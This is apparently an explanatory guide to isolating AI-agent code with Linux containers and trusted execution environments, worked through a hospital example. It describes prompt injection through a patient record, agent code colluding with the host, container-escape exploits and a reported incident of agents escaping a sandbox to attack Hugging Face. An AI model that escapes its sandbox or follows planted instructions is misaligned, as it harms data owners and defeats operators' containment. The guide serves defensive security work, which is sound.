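# Trusted execution environments and containers as isolation boundaries for code run by AI agents

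## Who must be protected from whom when an agent runs code

Containers and trusted execution environments (TEEs) both put a boundary around a running program. In a container, the operating system restricts what the program can do to the machine. In a TEE, the processor protects the program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and whoever administers the machine. Both technologies are older than today's AI agents, but researchers and vendors now propose using them for agents because an agent writes and runs programs, often before anyone has read them.

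*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, defines an AI agent as a system in which a large language model works through a multi-step task with little or no human intervention between steps. The model plans, calls outside tools, reads and writes a lasting memory and coordinates with other agents. Running code is one of the tools, along with web search, database queries and file access.

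### From text to a running process

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, extracts code from that text, runs it in an interpreter such as Python, and adds the output to the model's next input. Some of the code an agent runs comes from elsewhere. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists third-party scripts that an agent retrieved while working and tool plugins of unknown origin, alongside model-generated shell commands. All of these are agent code, meaning code that an AI agent writes or fetches and then runs without anyone reviewing it first.

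Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients return within a month of discharge. A software company, the agent operator, runs an agent for the hospital on a machine rented from a cloud operator. The hospital uploads its patient records and asks its question in plain English. The agent looks at the first rows of the file, writes a Python script that sorts the admissions by patient and counts the returns, downloads a statistics library the script needs, and runs the script. If the script stops with an error, the agent rewrites it and tries again. Nobody at the hospital or the software company reads any version of the script.

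The operating system runs the script in a process, a running program with its own memory. The process can compute with the data in that memory, but it has no direct access to the disk, the network or the memory of other processes, which are all managed by the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. When the script opens the file of records, Python sends the kernel a request, known as a system call. The kernel checks whether the process may read the file, fetches the data and copies it into the process's memory. Connecting to a server or starting a second program also requires a system call.

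By default, a process has the rights of the user account that started it, so a script run by an agent could open that user's saved passwords without the kernel blocking it. A sandbox, meaning any mechanism that confines a program, narrows those rights. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of AI coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited them informally, partly through a startup community and a university course, and treats the figure as anecdotal.

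The kernel's control depends on the processor, which runs code at different privilege levels. Less privileged code cannot execute certain instructions, such as those that change which memory a program can reach. On Intel and AMD processors the levels are called rings, with the kernel in ring 0 and applications in ring 3. Arm processors number the levels in the opposite direction, with applications at exception level 0 and the kernel at exception level 1 (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., *Airlock*, 2026). During a system call the processor switches to the kernel's level and continues at an entry point that the kernel set in advance, so a process cannot jump to a kernel instruction of its choice.

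Cloud machines usually have a further layer, the hypervisor. Omar's *Intel SGX Computational Background* describes it as software that partitions a computer's resources between several operating systems and gives each a fixed number of virtual processors. Each operating system and its programs form a virtual machine. The cloud operator rents virtual machines to customers, called tenants, and several tenants may share one physical computer. The hypervisor has more privilege (level 2 on Arm) than any tenant's kernel and can read every tenant's memory unless special hardware prevents it. Engineers call the system inside a virtual machine the guest, and the physical machine and system software outside the boundary the host.

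### Containment and shielding

This hierarchy protects whatever has more privilege from whatever has less. The rings protect the operating system from applications, as Intel (2015) put it in slides on Software Guard Extensions (SGX), its first technology for TEEs on ordinary processors. They don't protect an application from a hostile operating system. A cloud customer must therefore trust many parties. *Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven* (Baumann, Peinado and Hunt, 2014) lists them: the provider's hypervisor, firmware and management software; its administrators; the cleaners and security guards who can reach the hardware; and the police of any country in which the provider keeps a copy of the data.

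Containment protects the host and its other users from the code inside the boundary, while shielding protects the code and data inside the boundary from the host and its operator. Baumann and colleagues introduced the term "shielded execution" and described it as "essentially the inverse of sandboxing". Under their definition, the rest of the system can observe the program's inputs and outputs but none of its intermediate states, and can affect the program's behaviour only by refusing to run it or by withholding resources.

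Containers do the first job. The *Application Container Security Guide* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes them as operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging. On Linux, a container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have a restricted view of it and restricted rights on it. The hospital's script could access only the files that somebody had placed in its container. But the kernel that enforces these restrictions can read everything in the container's memory, and so can anyone who controls the kernel.

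TEEs protect code and data from the host that runs them. The Confidential Computing Consortium's industry white paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as an environment that provides some assurance that unauthorized entities cannot view data in use inside it, and cannot add, remove or alter that data or the code. These entities may include other applications, the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the infrastructure's owner and anyone else with physical access. A TEE may cover part of one process, called an enclave, as in Intel SGX, or a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, as in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes SGX as a design for a computer on which all the privileged software is potentially malicious. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Software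 Guard eXtensions (SGX)* page, only threads inside an enclave can access its memory, and the processor encrypts the contents before they leave its last cache.

All three properties in the Consortium's definition protect the code from outsiders, but none limits what the code can do to them. A confidential virtual machine does contain its guest, but this containment comes from virtualization, so a virtual machine without the extra hardware protection would provide it too.

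Researchers noticed early that each technology protects only one side. In *MiniBox*, Li, McCune and colleagues (2014) built what they called the first two-way sandbox for ordinary compiled programs on x86, the processor family of Intel and AMD, which required two attacker models. To protect the application, they assumed an attacker who runs arbitrary code in the operating system and answers the application's system calls with false results of their choosing. To protect the operating system, they assumed that the application itself is the attacker and can make any system call with carefully chosen parameters. *MVVM* (2024) applied the same two-way protection to AI agents. Its design places the agent in a hardware enclave, which hides prompts and model weights from the host, and runs it under WebAssembly, a portable code format whose runtime gives a program access only to the files and connections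 on an explicit list.

### Naming the attacker

A threat model states who the attacker is, what the attacker controls and what must be protected. The Linux kernel has two. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* explains that kernel developers have traditionally trusted the hardware, firmware and bootloader, and have assumed that the main attacker is in user space, where ordinary processes run. For a kernel running as the guest in a confidential virtual machine, the paper adds a second attacker, a misbehaving host that controls the guest's communication with most of the hardware. This makes sense even if the host is not malicious, because its software is large and a guest that does not depend on it is safer when that software has a flaw.

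The trusted computing base (TCB) for a security property is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break that property. "Trusted" means only that the property depends on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust. Each property has its own TCB, so one machine has several. If a container is used to stop the hospital's script from changing another user's files, the host's kernel is in the TCB. If a confidential virtual machine is used to stop the cloud operator from reading the records, the host's kernel is not in the TCB, but the processor, its firmware and the software inside the virtual machine are.

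Whether a container or a TEE is more secure depends on the attacker. A container helps against a script that tries to delete files on the host, and an enclave helps against an administrator who copies the host's memory, but neither by itself adds anything against the other attacker. The threat model matters even when comparing tools that do the same job. Prasakis declined to rank macOS's built-in sandbox, Seatbelt, against small virtual machines without first asking which threat model applied.

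Nearly all of these threat models leave out availability. Reshetova and Bilbao exclude denial of service because the host keeps full control of processor time, memory and bandwidth, and the Confidential Computing Consortium excludes it too. A cloud operator can therefore refuse to run the hospital's script even if the hospital uses a TEE.

### The attackers around an agent

For agents in particular, Forough and colleagues distinguish four classes of attacker.

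- The external attacker controls no privileged software and works through what the agent reads. The usual method is prompt injection: the attacker plants text in a document or a web page, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. In the hospital's case, a free-text note in one patient's record could tell the agent to send the whole file to some address.
- The compromised co-tenant controls another workload on the same physical machine but not the hypervisor. Such an attacker relies on side channels, which are ways to learn a secret from the effects of a computation, here from the timing of the processor's cache or from contention for the memory bus.
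- The malicious infrastructure operator controls the hypervisor, the cloud's management software and the configuration of the hardware. This attacker can read and modify the memory of an unprotected virtual machine, intercept unencrypted traffic and decide when each program runs.
- The compromised agent is one of several agents that work together. It plants false information in their shared memory, forges messages and steers the decisions of its peers.

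TEEs exist mainly to protect against the infrastructure operator. Forough and colleagues say they also give meaningful protection against co-tenants and let cooperating agents check what software their peers are running. They do not claim that a TEE stops prompt injection, since an agent that mistakes a planted sentence for an instruction can still leak the data through its own outputs. The survey orders the four classes of attacker by increasing strength, which seems wrong for the last class, because a hijacked agent controls far less of the machine than a cloud operator does.

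The compromised agent in the list attacks other agents, and no class covers agent code that attacks the machine it runs on. Forough and colleagues elsewhere count malicious model-written code outside a sandbox among the threats to an agent's actions, but they focus on hardware that protects the agent from the machine. For anyone who runs agents on their own computer, an attack on that computer is the main case. In Prasakis's threat model, the agent is the adversary and has full privileges inside the sandbox, and it makes no difference whether an injected prompt or the model's own error turned it hostile. He separates two boundaries that such an agent may cross. The host boundary protects the host's files and programs, while the network boundary protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and protects outsiders from the agent. His example for the network boundary is the incident in which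 OpenAI's agents found and chained several vulnerabilities, escaped their sandbox to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Abdollahi and colleagues, who include two of the survey's three authors, combine the two directions. They assume that agent code may already have taken over the kernel of its own virtual machine, that the host's operating system and hypervisor may also be malicious, and that the agent code and the host may collude. Collusion makes the problem harder than defending against each separately, because malicious code can leak secrets to the host by encoding them in the values or timing of its requests to virtual devices. A shield designed on the assumption that the code inside is trustworthy cannot prevent this.

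### What each party to the hospital's analysis fears

The hospital can encrypt the records on the disk and on the network, but the script needs them in readable form to count anything. The Consortium calls this third state "data in use", and medical records are among its examples of data that need protection in every state. While the script runs, five parties have a stake in the machine, counting the script as one.

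| Party | What is at stake | Danger from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The patient records and a correct answer | Staff of the cloud operator or the agent operator read the records; another tenant infers parts of them through a side channel; the script sends them to a stranger |
| Agent operator | Its passwords and access keys, its instructions to the model, its standing with customers | The cloud operator copies the keys; the script steals them; a sentence in a hospital document takes over the agent |
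| Cloud operator | The hypervisor, the hardware and the service to all tenants | The script breaks out of its boundary, or attacks other companies from the cloud operator's network |
| Other tenants | Their own data and computing time | The script reads their memory or crowds them off the processor |
| Script | Nothing of its own, though the hospital needs it to run unaltered | The host changes its code, its input or the answers to its system calls |

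The hospital wants both shielding from the two companies whose machine and agent it uses and containment of the script. Containment matters most at the network, because the script is the one program that must hold the records in readable form. The agent operator has similar needs for its access keys. The cloud operator and the other tenants need only containment, and the hospital's shielding may even work against them, because it prevents the cloud operator's staff from inspecting the script's memory to see whether it is counting patients or searching for a flaw in the hypervisor.

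## How a Linux container restricts a process

A Linux container is a group of ordinary processes restricted by several separate kernel features rather than a single mechanism. Docker, a widely used program for building and running containers, turns these features on when it starts a container. Each feature restricts something different, and an administrator can loosen one while the others stay in force. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for people who run the coding agent Claude Code, includes a command for a hardened container that sets most of these features individually.

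| Kernel feature | What it controls | Setting in Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Which files, processes and network connections exist for the process | On by default; `--network none` removes the outside network |
| Control groups | How much memory and processor time it can use | `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` |
| Capabilities | Which of the administrator's powers it holds | `--cap-drop ALL` removes them all |
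| User namespaces | Which host user its user ID stands for | `userns-remap`, off by default |
| Seccomp | Which system calls it can make | A default filter, or `--security-opt seccomp=` and a file |
| AppArmor | Which paths it can read, write or execute | A default profile, or `--security-opt apparmor=` and a name |

### Namespaces

A namespace gives a group of processes their own version of something that the whole machine would otherwise share. The mount namespace holds the list of filesystems and the directories where they appear. Docker builds the container's root directory from an image, a package of a program's files and libraries, and then mounts (attaches) any host folders the administrator has named. If the agent operator mounts only the hospital's upload folder, at `/data`, the script can open files there but not the operator's login keys, because their path doesn't exist inside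 the container. The protection depends on which folders are mounted, and Anthropic warns against mounting directories such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`, which hold access keys.

The process ID (PID) namespace does the same for the list of running programs. In an example session in the Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)*, a shell started in a new PID namespace has process number 1, as if it were the first program on the machine, and a listing of all processes shows only the shell and the listing command. A process cannot stop or inspect another one that has no number in its namespace. Before listing the processes, the session mounts a new copy of `/proc`, the directory of kernel-generated files that the listing command reads. With the host's copy still in place, the listing would show the host's processes, so the two namespaces have to be used together.

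A new network namespace has no connection to the outside. In Anthropic's hardened container, domain name lookups and connections to other machines both fail. To give the agent limited access, the administrator runs a proxy (a program that forwards requests) on the host and mounts the proxy's socket into the container. The socket is a file through which two processes on the same machine exchange data, so it works without a network in the container. The proxy can restrict requests to a list of domains, and it can add passwords to the requests so that the agent never holds the passwords.

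Some resources have no namespace. Docker lists the calendar clock and the kernel's keyring, which stores cryptographic keys, among those a container shares with the host. Loading a kernel module also affects every process on the machine. The kernel features described below have to protect these shared resources.

### Control groups

The kernel uses control groups, or cgroups, to track and limit the total resources a group of processes uses, which namespaces do not do. Anthropic's example limits the container to 2 gigabytes of memory, two processors' worth of CPU time and 100 processes.

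The kernel enforces each limit differently. When the group has used its share of processor time, the kernel pauses the group's processes until the next accounting period. Once the group has 100 processes, the kernel will not start another, which stops a fork bomb, a program that endlessly launches copies of itself. When the group runs out of memory and the kernel cannot free any, it kills a process in the group. If the hospital's script repeatedly loads the whole admissions file into memory, the kernel kills the script and the other tenants' programs keep running.

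Cgroups depend on the other features. For example, Docker's default seccomp profile blocks the system calls `acct` and `quotactl` because a container could use them to disable its own resource limits or accounting.

### Capabilities

On a traditional Unix system, the administrator's account, called root, has user ID 0 and passes almost every permission check. Linux divides root's power into capabilities, and a process can have some without the others. `CAP_SYS_TIME` lets a process set the clock, `CAP_SYS_MODULE` lets it load kernel modules, and `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` lets it ignore the permissions on files. A process with user ID 0 and no capabilities can still use files that belong to root, but it cannot do any of these things.

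Some capabilities grant much more power than others. In Docker's table of blocked system calls, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` alone controls mounting filesystems, joining other namespaces, turning swap files on and off, and loading programs into the kernel's BPF interpreter. A container with this capability has nearly all of root's power. Programs in containers often run as root, so it matters which capabilities they have. Anthropic's command removes all capabilities and also runs the agent as user 1000.

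A process could regain privileges it has lost by starting a set-user-ID program, which runs with the rights of the file's owner instead of those of the user who started it. The `sudo` command gives an ordinary user root's rights in this way. If a process has the `no_new_privs` flag, the kernel does not let any program it starts have more privileges than the process already has.

### User namespaces

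A user namespace lets a process have one user ID inside a container and another outside it. In an example from Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace*, the container receives 65,536 host user IDs starting at 231072. The kernel stores this mapping as three numbers: the first ID inside, the first ID outside and the length of the range.

`0 231072 65536`

To find the outside ID, the kernel adds 231072 to the inside one.

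| User ID in the container | User ID on the host |
|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 231072 |
| 1 | 231073 |
| 1000 | 232072 |
| 65535 | 296607 |

When a process in the container opens a file, the kernel translates the process's user ID to the host's numbering and compares the result with the file's owner. Container root therefore appears as user 231072, an account that owns nothing on the host except the container's files. If the script escaped its other restrictions, it would still have only that account's rights. The host ID ranges of two containers must not overlap, because processes with the same host ID would have the same rights to each other's files.

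Root inside the user namespace can have every capability, but each one works only on resources that belong to that namespace. When container root changes the hostname, the kernel checks for `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in the user namespace that owns the process's hostname namespace, so the change succeeds and affects only the container. Setting the clock fails because it requires a capability in the host's original user namespace. `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` applies only to files whose user and group both appear in the container's map.

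This last rule can limit access to files in shared folders. If the uploaded patient file belongs to host user 1000, its owner's ID is outside the range from 231072 to 296607. Inside the container, the owner appears as user 65534, Linux's default substitute for an ID that has no mapping, and the script gets only the access that the file grants to everyone. The agent operator has to change the file's ownership in advance. Docker leaves user namespaces off unless an administrator enables them, so root in an ordinary Docker container has the same user ID as root on the host.

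Since Linux 3.8, an ordinary user can create a user namespace and map only their own ID into it. With the map `0 1000 1`, user 1000 appears as root inside the namespace and can create the other kinds of namespace from there. This also lets ordinary users reach kernel code that only root could reach before. The map doesn't protect the user's own files, because the kernel still treats the process as user 1000 when it checks file permissions. A sandbox built this way has to hide those files by leaving them out of its mount namespace.

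### Seccomp filters

Most programs use only a small fraction of the kernel's system calls, but they can still exploit a flaw in any of the others. Seccomp, short for secure computing, lets a process give up the calls it doesn't need. Its original strict mode permits only reading, writing, exiting and returning from a signal handler, which is too little for a Python script. Filter mode, or seccomp-bpf, runs a small program before each system call to decide what should happen. The filter's language is Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), originally a language for selecting network packets.

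A process installs a filter by passing it to the kernel in a system call. Docker arranges for the new process to do this shortly before the container's own program starts. Child processes inherit the filter, and it stays in place when a process starts a different program, so the hospital's script cannot escape it by launching a shell. A process can add more filters if the existing ones permit the system call, but the kernel runs all of them and applies the strictest result, so a new filter cannot loosen an earlier one.

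The kernel accepts a filter only from a process that has either `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` or the `no_new_privs` flag. The Linux man page *seccomp(2)* describes the attack that this rule prevents. A user installs a filter that makes `setuid`, the call that changes a process's user ID, report success without changing the ID. The user then starts a set-user-ID program that does some work as root and calls `setuid` to give up its privileges. The program continues as root, and the user may be able to influence what it does. With `no_new_privs` set, the program would not have gained root privileges when it started.

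For each call, the filter receives the system call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call and up to six arguments as raw 64-bit numbers. This data is read-only (Kerrisk, 2025, *Seccomp*), so a filter can refuse a call but cannot alter it. The architecture matters because the same number can mean different calls on different architectures. A 64-bit Intel or AMD processor also runs programs that use the older 32-bit numbering, so a filter that doesn't check the architecture may let through a call it was meant to block.

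An example program in the Linux man-pages builds a short filter of this kind. When the program is given call number 59 (`execve`, which starts another program), the filter's instructions amount to the following:

```
1  load the architecture code
2  if it is not x86-64, go to line 8
3  load the system call number
4  if it is 0x40000000 or more, go to line 8
5  if it is not 59, go to line 7
6  refuse the call and return error 99
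7  allow the call
8  kill the process
```

Line 4 detects calls made through x32, a numbering scheme that shares x86-64's architecture code but adds 0x40000000 to each call number. The man page's example runs the filter on `whoami`, a command that prints the current user's name. When the filter refuses call 59, `whoami` does not start. When it refuses call 1, `write`, the command starts but prints nothing. When it refuses call 295, which `whoami` does not use, the command prints the name as usual.

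This filter is a deny-list, since it allows every system call it doesn't list. The Linux man-pages recommend an allow-list wherever possible, because new kernels add system calls and a deny-list must be updated to cover them. Filters can return eight verdicts, listed here from strictest to most permissive.

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| KILL_PROCESS | Ends the whole process |
| KILL_THREAD | Ends only the thread that made the call |
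| TRAP | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal |
| ERRNO | Skips the call and returns an error number |
| USER_NOTIF | Passes the decision to a supervising process |
| TRACE | Passes the decision to a tracer, such as a debugger |
| LOG | Records the call, then carries it out |
| ALLOW | Carries out the call |

#### Why a filter cannot judge a file name

A file path does not fit in a system call argument, so a program opening a file passes the kernel a pointer to the path in the program's own memory. BPF filters cannot follow pointers, so a filter cannot read the path and cannot allow one file while refusing another. It can still refuse all file opens, or all opens for writing, because the access mode is passed as a plain number among the arguments.

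A seccomp filter can check a system call's raw arguments but cannot follow a pointer to read a file path. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, this restriction rules out time-of-check-to-time-of-use attacks, a common attack on systems that check calls. If a filter could read the path, one thread of a program could ask to open `/data/admissions.csv` and get the filter's approval. A second thread could then overwrite the path with the name of a forbidden file before the kernel read it, and the kernel would open that file. The raw arguments are safe from this attack because the program cannot change them once the call has begun.

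A newer call for creating processes, `clone3`, takes its options from a structure in memory. A *seccomp* filter cannot read that structure, so it cannot check whether the caller is also requesting a new namespace. The seccomp profile in Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, therefore blocks `clone3` unless the container has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. The blocked call returns error 38, which means that the kernel lacks the call, and the C library then falls back to the older `clone`, whose options the filter can read.

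USER_NOTIF gets around the restriction by letting the supervising process copy the path out of the program's memory and decide whether to allow the call. If the supervisor allows it, it opens the file itself and hands the open file to the program. This is safe if the supervisor uses its own copy of the path throughout. Each call that the filter forwards requires extra switches between processes.

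#### What Docker's default filter blocks

Docker's default profile is an allow-list of system calls, some of which are allowed only with certain arguments. Any other call fails with an error. Docker says the profile blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls. That figure may be out of date, since Docker's table of significant blocked calls now has more than 50 rows, although the profile blocks a few of those only in part.

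Many entries protect things that lack a namespace, such as the clock and the keyring. Others cover calls that load a kernel module, start a new kernel, reboot the host, mount a filesystem or create a namespace. Most of the blocked operations also require a capability, so the filter is a backup in case the container has kept that capability or the kernel's own check is flawed. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6* notes that seccomp can catch actions that the other layers would allow.

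Some entries respond to particular vulnerabilities. The profile blocks the three calls of `io_uring`, an interface for fast input and output, because attackers could use flaws in it to break out of containers. In 2026, after the discovery of a flaw that let a process gain privileges (CVE-2026-31431), Docker also stopped containers from creating AF_ALG sockets, which give programs access to the kernel's cryptographic functions. The filter can recognise this socket type because it is a plain number. But on some older architectures the `socketcall` call takes that number from memory, so Docker had to block `socketcall` entirely.

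Docker calls its default system call filter "moderately protective" and advises against changing it. The Linux kernel's developers write in their documentation that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for building one, and they recommend combining it with other protection, such as a Linux Security Module.

### AppArmor

Linux Security Modules are additional sets of access rules inside the kernel. The kernel consults them at fixed points in its code, such as just before it opens a file or creates a connection. By then it has copied the path from the program's memory and found the file, so a module can check the name without the risk that another thread changes it.

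Docker's documentation covers the AppArmor module, which Ubuntu and Debian use by default. An administrator writes a profile of rules about paths, network use and capabilities, then loads it into the kernel. A profile for the hospital's script, without the usual header lines, might look like this.

```
profile hospital-script {
  file,
  network inet tcp,
  deny /data/** wl,
  deny /data/keys/** rwklx,
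}
```

The word `file` permits access to all files, and the `deny` rules make exceptions. Two asterisks match everything below a directory. The letters name kinds of access: `r` for reading, `w` for writing, `k` for locking, `l` for creating a link and `x` for executing. Under this profile, the script can read the patient files in `/data` but not change them, and it cannot use `/data/keys` at all. The profile blocks links to protected files because AppArmor applies its rules by path. If the script could give a protected file a second name elsewhere, other rules would apply to that name.

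AppArmor applies to root too. Docker demonstrates this with a longer profile for the web server nginx. Under this profile, a root shell inside the container cannot create a file in root's home directory or start another shell, although ordinary file permissions would allow both. The profile covers every program in the container, according to *Using custom apparmor profiles with Docker containers*, a page from the AppArmor project's wiki. An agent therefore gains no access by downloading and running a new program.

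Docker's default profile, `docker-default`, is far more permissive. Its template, in a copy that Google publishes, allows all network use, capabilities and file access, with exceptions mainly for files through which a process could change the kernel's settings. According to a correction in Moby's source code, the profile is meant to block writing everywhere in `/proc` except in the directories of individual processes and in the settings for shared memory. An earlier version blocked the shared-memory settings by mistake because a pattern in the rule matched more paths than its author intended.

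The default profile would not stop the script from reading any patient file in its container. To limit the script to some of the hospital's files, the agent operator has to write a custom profile. AppArmor's complain mode helps by logging what the profile would have blocked while letting the program continue.

### One file, every check

Suppose the hospital's script runs as user 1000 in a Docker container with user namespaces enabled, the default seccomp filter and the AppArmor profile above. The agent operator has mounted the upload folder at `/data` and made host user 232072 the owner of `admissions.csv` and the only user allowed to read it. The script calls Python's `open()` function on the file.

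1. Python calls the C library, which turns the request into a system call named `openat`. (Since version 2.26, the GNU C library has used this call even when a program asks for the older `open`.) The library passes the call number, the address of the path and a number that stands for read-only access, and the processor switches to the kernel's level.
2. The kernel runs the seccomp filter, which approves `openat` without regard to the file.
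3. The kernel copies the path into its own memory and follows it through the container's mount namespace, from the root directory to `data` and on to the file. At each directory it checks that the process may pass. If nobody had mounted the folder, the search would end here with the error that no such file exists.
4. The kernel checks the file's permissions. It translates user 1000 to host user 232072, which matches the owner, and the owner may read. The script needs no capability.
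5. AppArmor compares the path and the requested access with the profile. The profile permits reading in `/data`.
6. The kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that the script uses from now on in place of the path. As the script reads, the kernel counts the memory it uses towards the container's cgroup limit.

A small change in the request or the setup leads to a refusal by a different component.

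- **Seccomp refuses.** The script calls `open_by_handle_at`, which identifies a file by an internal handle instead of a path and could therefore reach files outside the mounted folders. The default filter blocks the call in step 2, before the kernel looks for any file. Docker gives an old container breakout as the reason for the entry.
- **The permission check refuses.** The file belongs to host user 1000, who alone may read it, and the script runs as root in the container. In step 4 the kernel compares 231072 with 1000 and finds no match. Even `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` doesn't help, because the container's map does not include host user 1000. Without the user namespace, root with that capability would have opened the file.
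- **AppArmor refuses.** The script opens `/data/keys/backup.key`, which belongs to its own user. The filter approves the call and the permissions match, but the profile denies the path in step 5.

Once the script has the patient records in memory, none of these checks tracks where they go. The script can send a record to a stranger with the same `write` call it uses to save a result, and a filter that blocks `write` would make the script useless. Whether the records stay in the container depends on the network namespace and the connections the operator has allowed.

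### Sandboxes without a container

Developers who run a coding agent on their own computer may not want to build a container image for it. Several tools apply the same kernel features directly to a single command. Prasakis lists Fence, which uses the program bubblewrap on Linux, and nono and Landrun, which use the Landlock security module.

Bubblewrap creates new namespaces, mounts the chosen directories in them, some read-only, and then starts the command. It needs no administrator rights because it uses a user namespace that maps only the developer's own ID. The command keeps the developer's rights to every file it can reach, so the protection comes from the choice of mounts.

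Anthropic's sandbox-runtime uses bubblewrap on Linux and Apple's Seatbelt on macOS. The developer lists the paths and internet domains a command may use. On Linux, the command runs in its own network namespace, and a proxy forwards its traffic only to the listed domains. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach other hosts by disguising the destination, because by default the proxy relies on the domain name the command supplies and does not decrypt the traffic.

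Landlock takes the place of AppArmor in this setting. An administrator has to load an AppArmor profile, whereas any process can use Landlock to restrict itself. The process first specifies which kinds of access to control, such as reading and writing files. It then lists the directories where that access is still allowed, sets `no_new_privs` and applies the rules to itself. The kernel denies those kinds of access everywhere else, both to the process and to any program it starts, and later rules can only tighten the restriction. In the traced call, Landlock would deny access to the file at step 5. The script could still see that the file exists, but under bubblewrap an unmounted file is missing.

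Comparing isolation methods, Anthropic rates the sandbox-runtime as "good" because of its secure defaults and calls the strength of Docker containers "setup dependent". These are a vendor's judgements without supporting measurements, but the reason for the difference is plausible. For example, a container started with Docker's `--privileged` option has every capability, no seccomp filter, and no AppArmor profile unless the administrator names one. Under both methods, agent code makes system calls to the host's kernel, so Anthropic recommends stronger isolation to anyone whose threat model includes a flaw in that kernel.

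## Host-kernel flaws, and sandboxes that bring their own kernel

The host kernel stores all of a Linux container's restrictions in its own memory, where the confined process cannot edit them. But if a kernel bug lets the process write to that memory, an attacker can give the process full root rights on the host, and its namespaces and filters no longer restrict it.

Seccomp makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. Once the filter allows a call, the kernel's code for that call runs with full privilege on arguments the program chose. The hospital's script has to open files, request memory and start threads, so it can reach any flaw in the code behind those calls. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a design for running agents on the cluster manager Kubernetes, concludes that one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape.

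In *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, Reeves, Tian and colleagues trace container escapes to misconfigurations and flaws in the container runtime, as well as kernel flaws. The runtime is the program that sets up the restrictions and starts the container. Fixing a kernel flaw requires a new host kernel and usually a reboot, while fixing a runtime flaw requires a new version of one program. No update fixes a misconfiguration, because the software is doing what the administrator told it to do.

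### Known exploits in a default container

In *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (2018), Lin, Lei and colleagues tested 88 published exploits. All 88 worked on plain Linux, and 50 still worked with Docker's default settings. A few exploits had two effects, so the rows below add up to slightly more than those totals.

| Effect of the exploit | Worked on plain Linux | Worked with default Docker |
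|---|---|---|
| Leaking sensitive information | 6 | 5 |
| Taking remote control of a program | 31 | 31 |
| Denial of service | 15 | 11 |
| Gaining root privileges | 37 | 4 |

The total of 50 is a poor measure of containment, because most of these exploits attacked a vulnerable program in the container from outside, such as a web application, and a container does not fix flaws in the programs it runs. The last row matters more for agent code, because root privileges on the host would let the hospital's script turn off its own restrictions.

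Capabilities, seccomp and the Linux Security Modules together stopped 32 of the 37 exploits in that row. Namespaces and control groups stopped only eight, nearly all of which the other features stopped too. Most of the protection came from capabilities. Docker gave a container 14 of the 38 capabilities that existed then, so an exploit that made its process root often gained only those 14. When the researchers added `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, which some containers need to configure their network, seven more exploits succeeded.

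All 11 successful exploits corrupted kernel memory and then used the kernel's function for assigning credentials to gain full root rights. Lin and colleagues restricted use of that function, which stopped all 11 with negligible slowdown.

Some protections overlapped. One exploit had to mount a filesystem, which seccomp and AppArmor both forbade, so it worked only after the researchers had relaxed both. Other exploits worked after a single change, either making the host's password file visible in the container or granting the container every capability.

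These results are dated, since the exploits are from 2016 and 2017. The exploits also targeted Linux in general, so someone trying specifically to escape from a container would probably succeed more often than four times in 37.

### Kernel flaws disclosed in 2026

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in a Linux kernel module for cryptography, became public on 29 April 2026 but had been in Linux since 2017. It let a process change a file without write permission. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape*, an ordinary user could change four bytes in the page cache of any file they could read, and could use this to become root. The page cache is the kernel's copy of file contents in memory, and processes inside and outside containers share it.

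Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, first released an update that disabled the module, then a new kernel that required a reboot. Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, warned that the flaw might also allow escapes from containers, although nobody had published a working escape at the time. The flaw led Docker to block AF_ALG sockets.

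Dirty Frag followed eight days later. It was a pair of flaws in the modules for IPsec, which encrypts network connections, and RxRPC, a protocol used by a network filesystem. Like Copy Fail, it changed files in memory and left the copies on disk intact, so standard monitoring tools missed it, the news site The Record reported. Someone had broken the agreement to keep the flaws secret until a patch was ready, so administrators at first had no new kernel to install. Until kernel updates arrived, Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) told them to block the modules, which disabled any private network connection that relied on IPsec.

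The script needs neither protocol to count patients. Local programs could reach the modules because a general-purpose kernel offers every program features that only a few need. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) says that administrators can safely block the IPsec modules on a machine that hasn't loaded them. They could also block other unused modules before anyone finds a flaw.

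### Flaws in the runtime

Docker normally uses a program called runc to start containers. Before the container's own program starts, runc has to make certain files in `/proc` unreadable or read-only, because the kernel uses them for settings that affect the whole host. In November 2025, a runc maintainer disclosed three flaws in how runc does this (Sarai, 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*).

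- In CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565, a malicious container could interfere with its own set-up, so that one of these files was writable inside it.
- In CVE-2025-52881, runc's own writes to `/proc` could end up in the wrong file. The container's AppArmor profile might then never take effect, or runc might change a host setting on the attacker's behalf.

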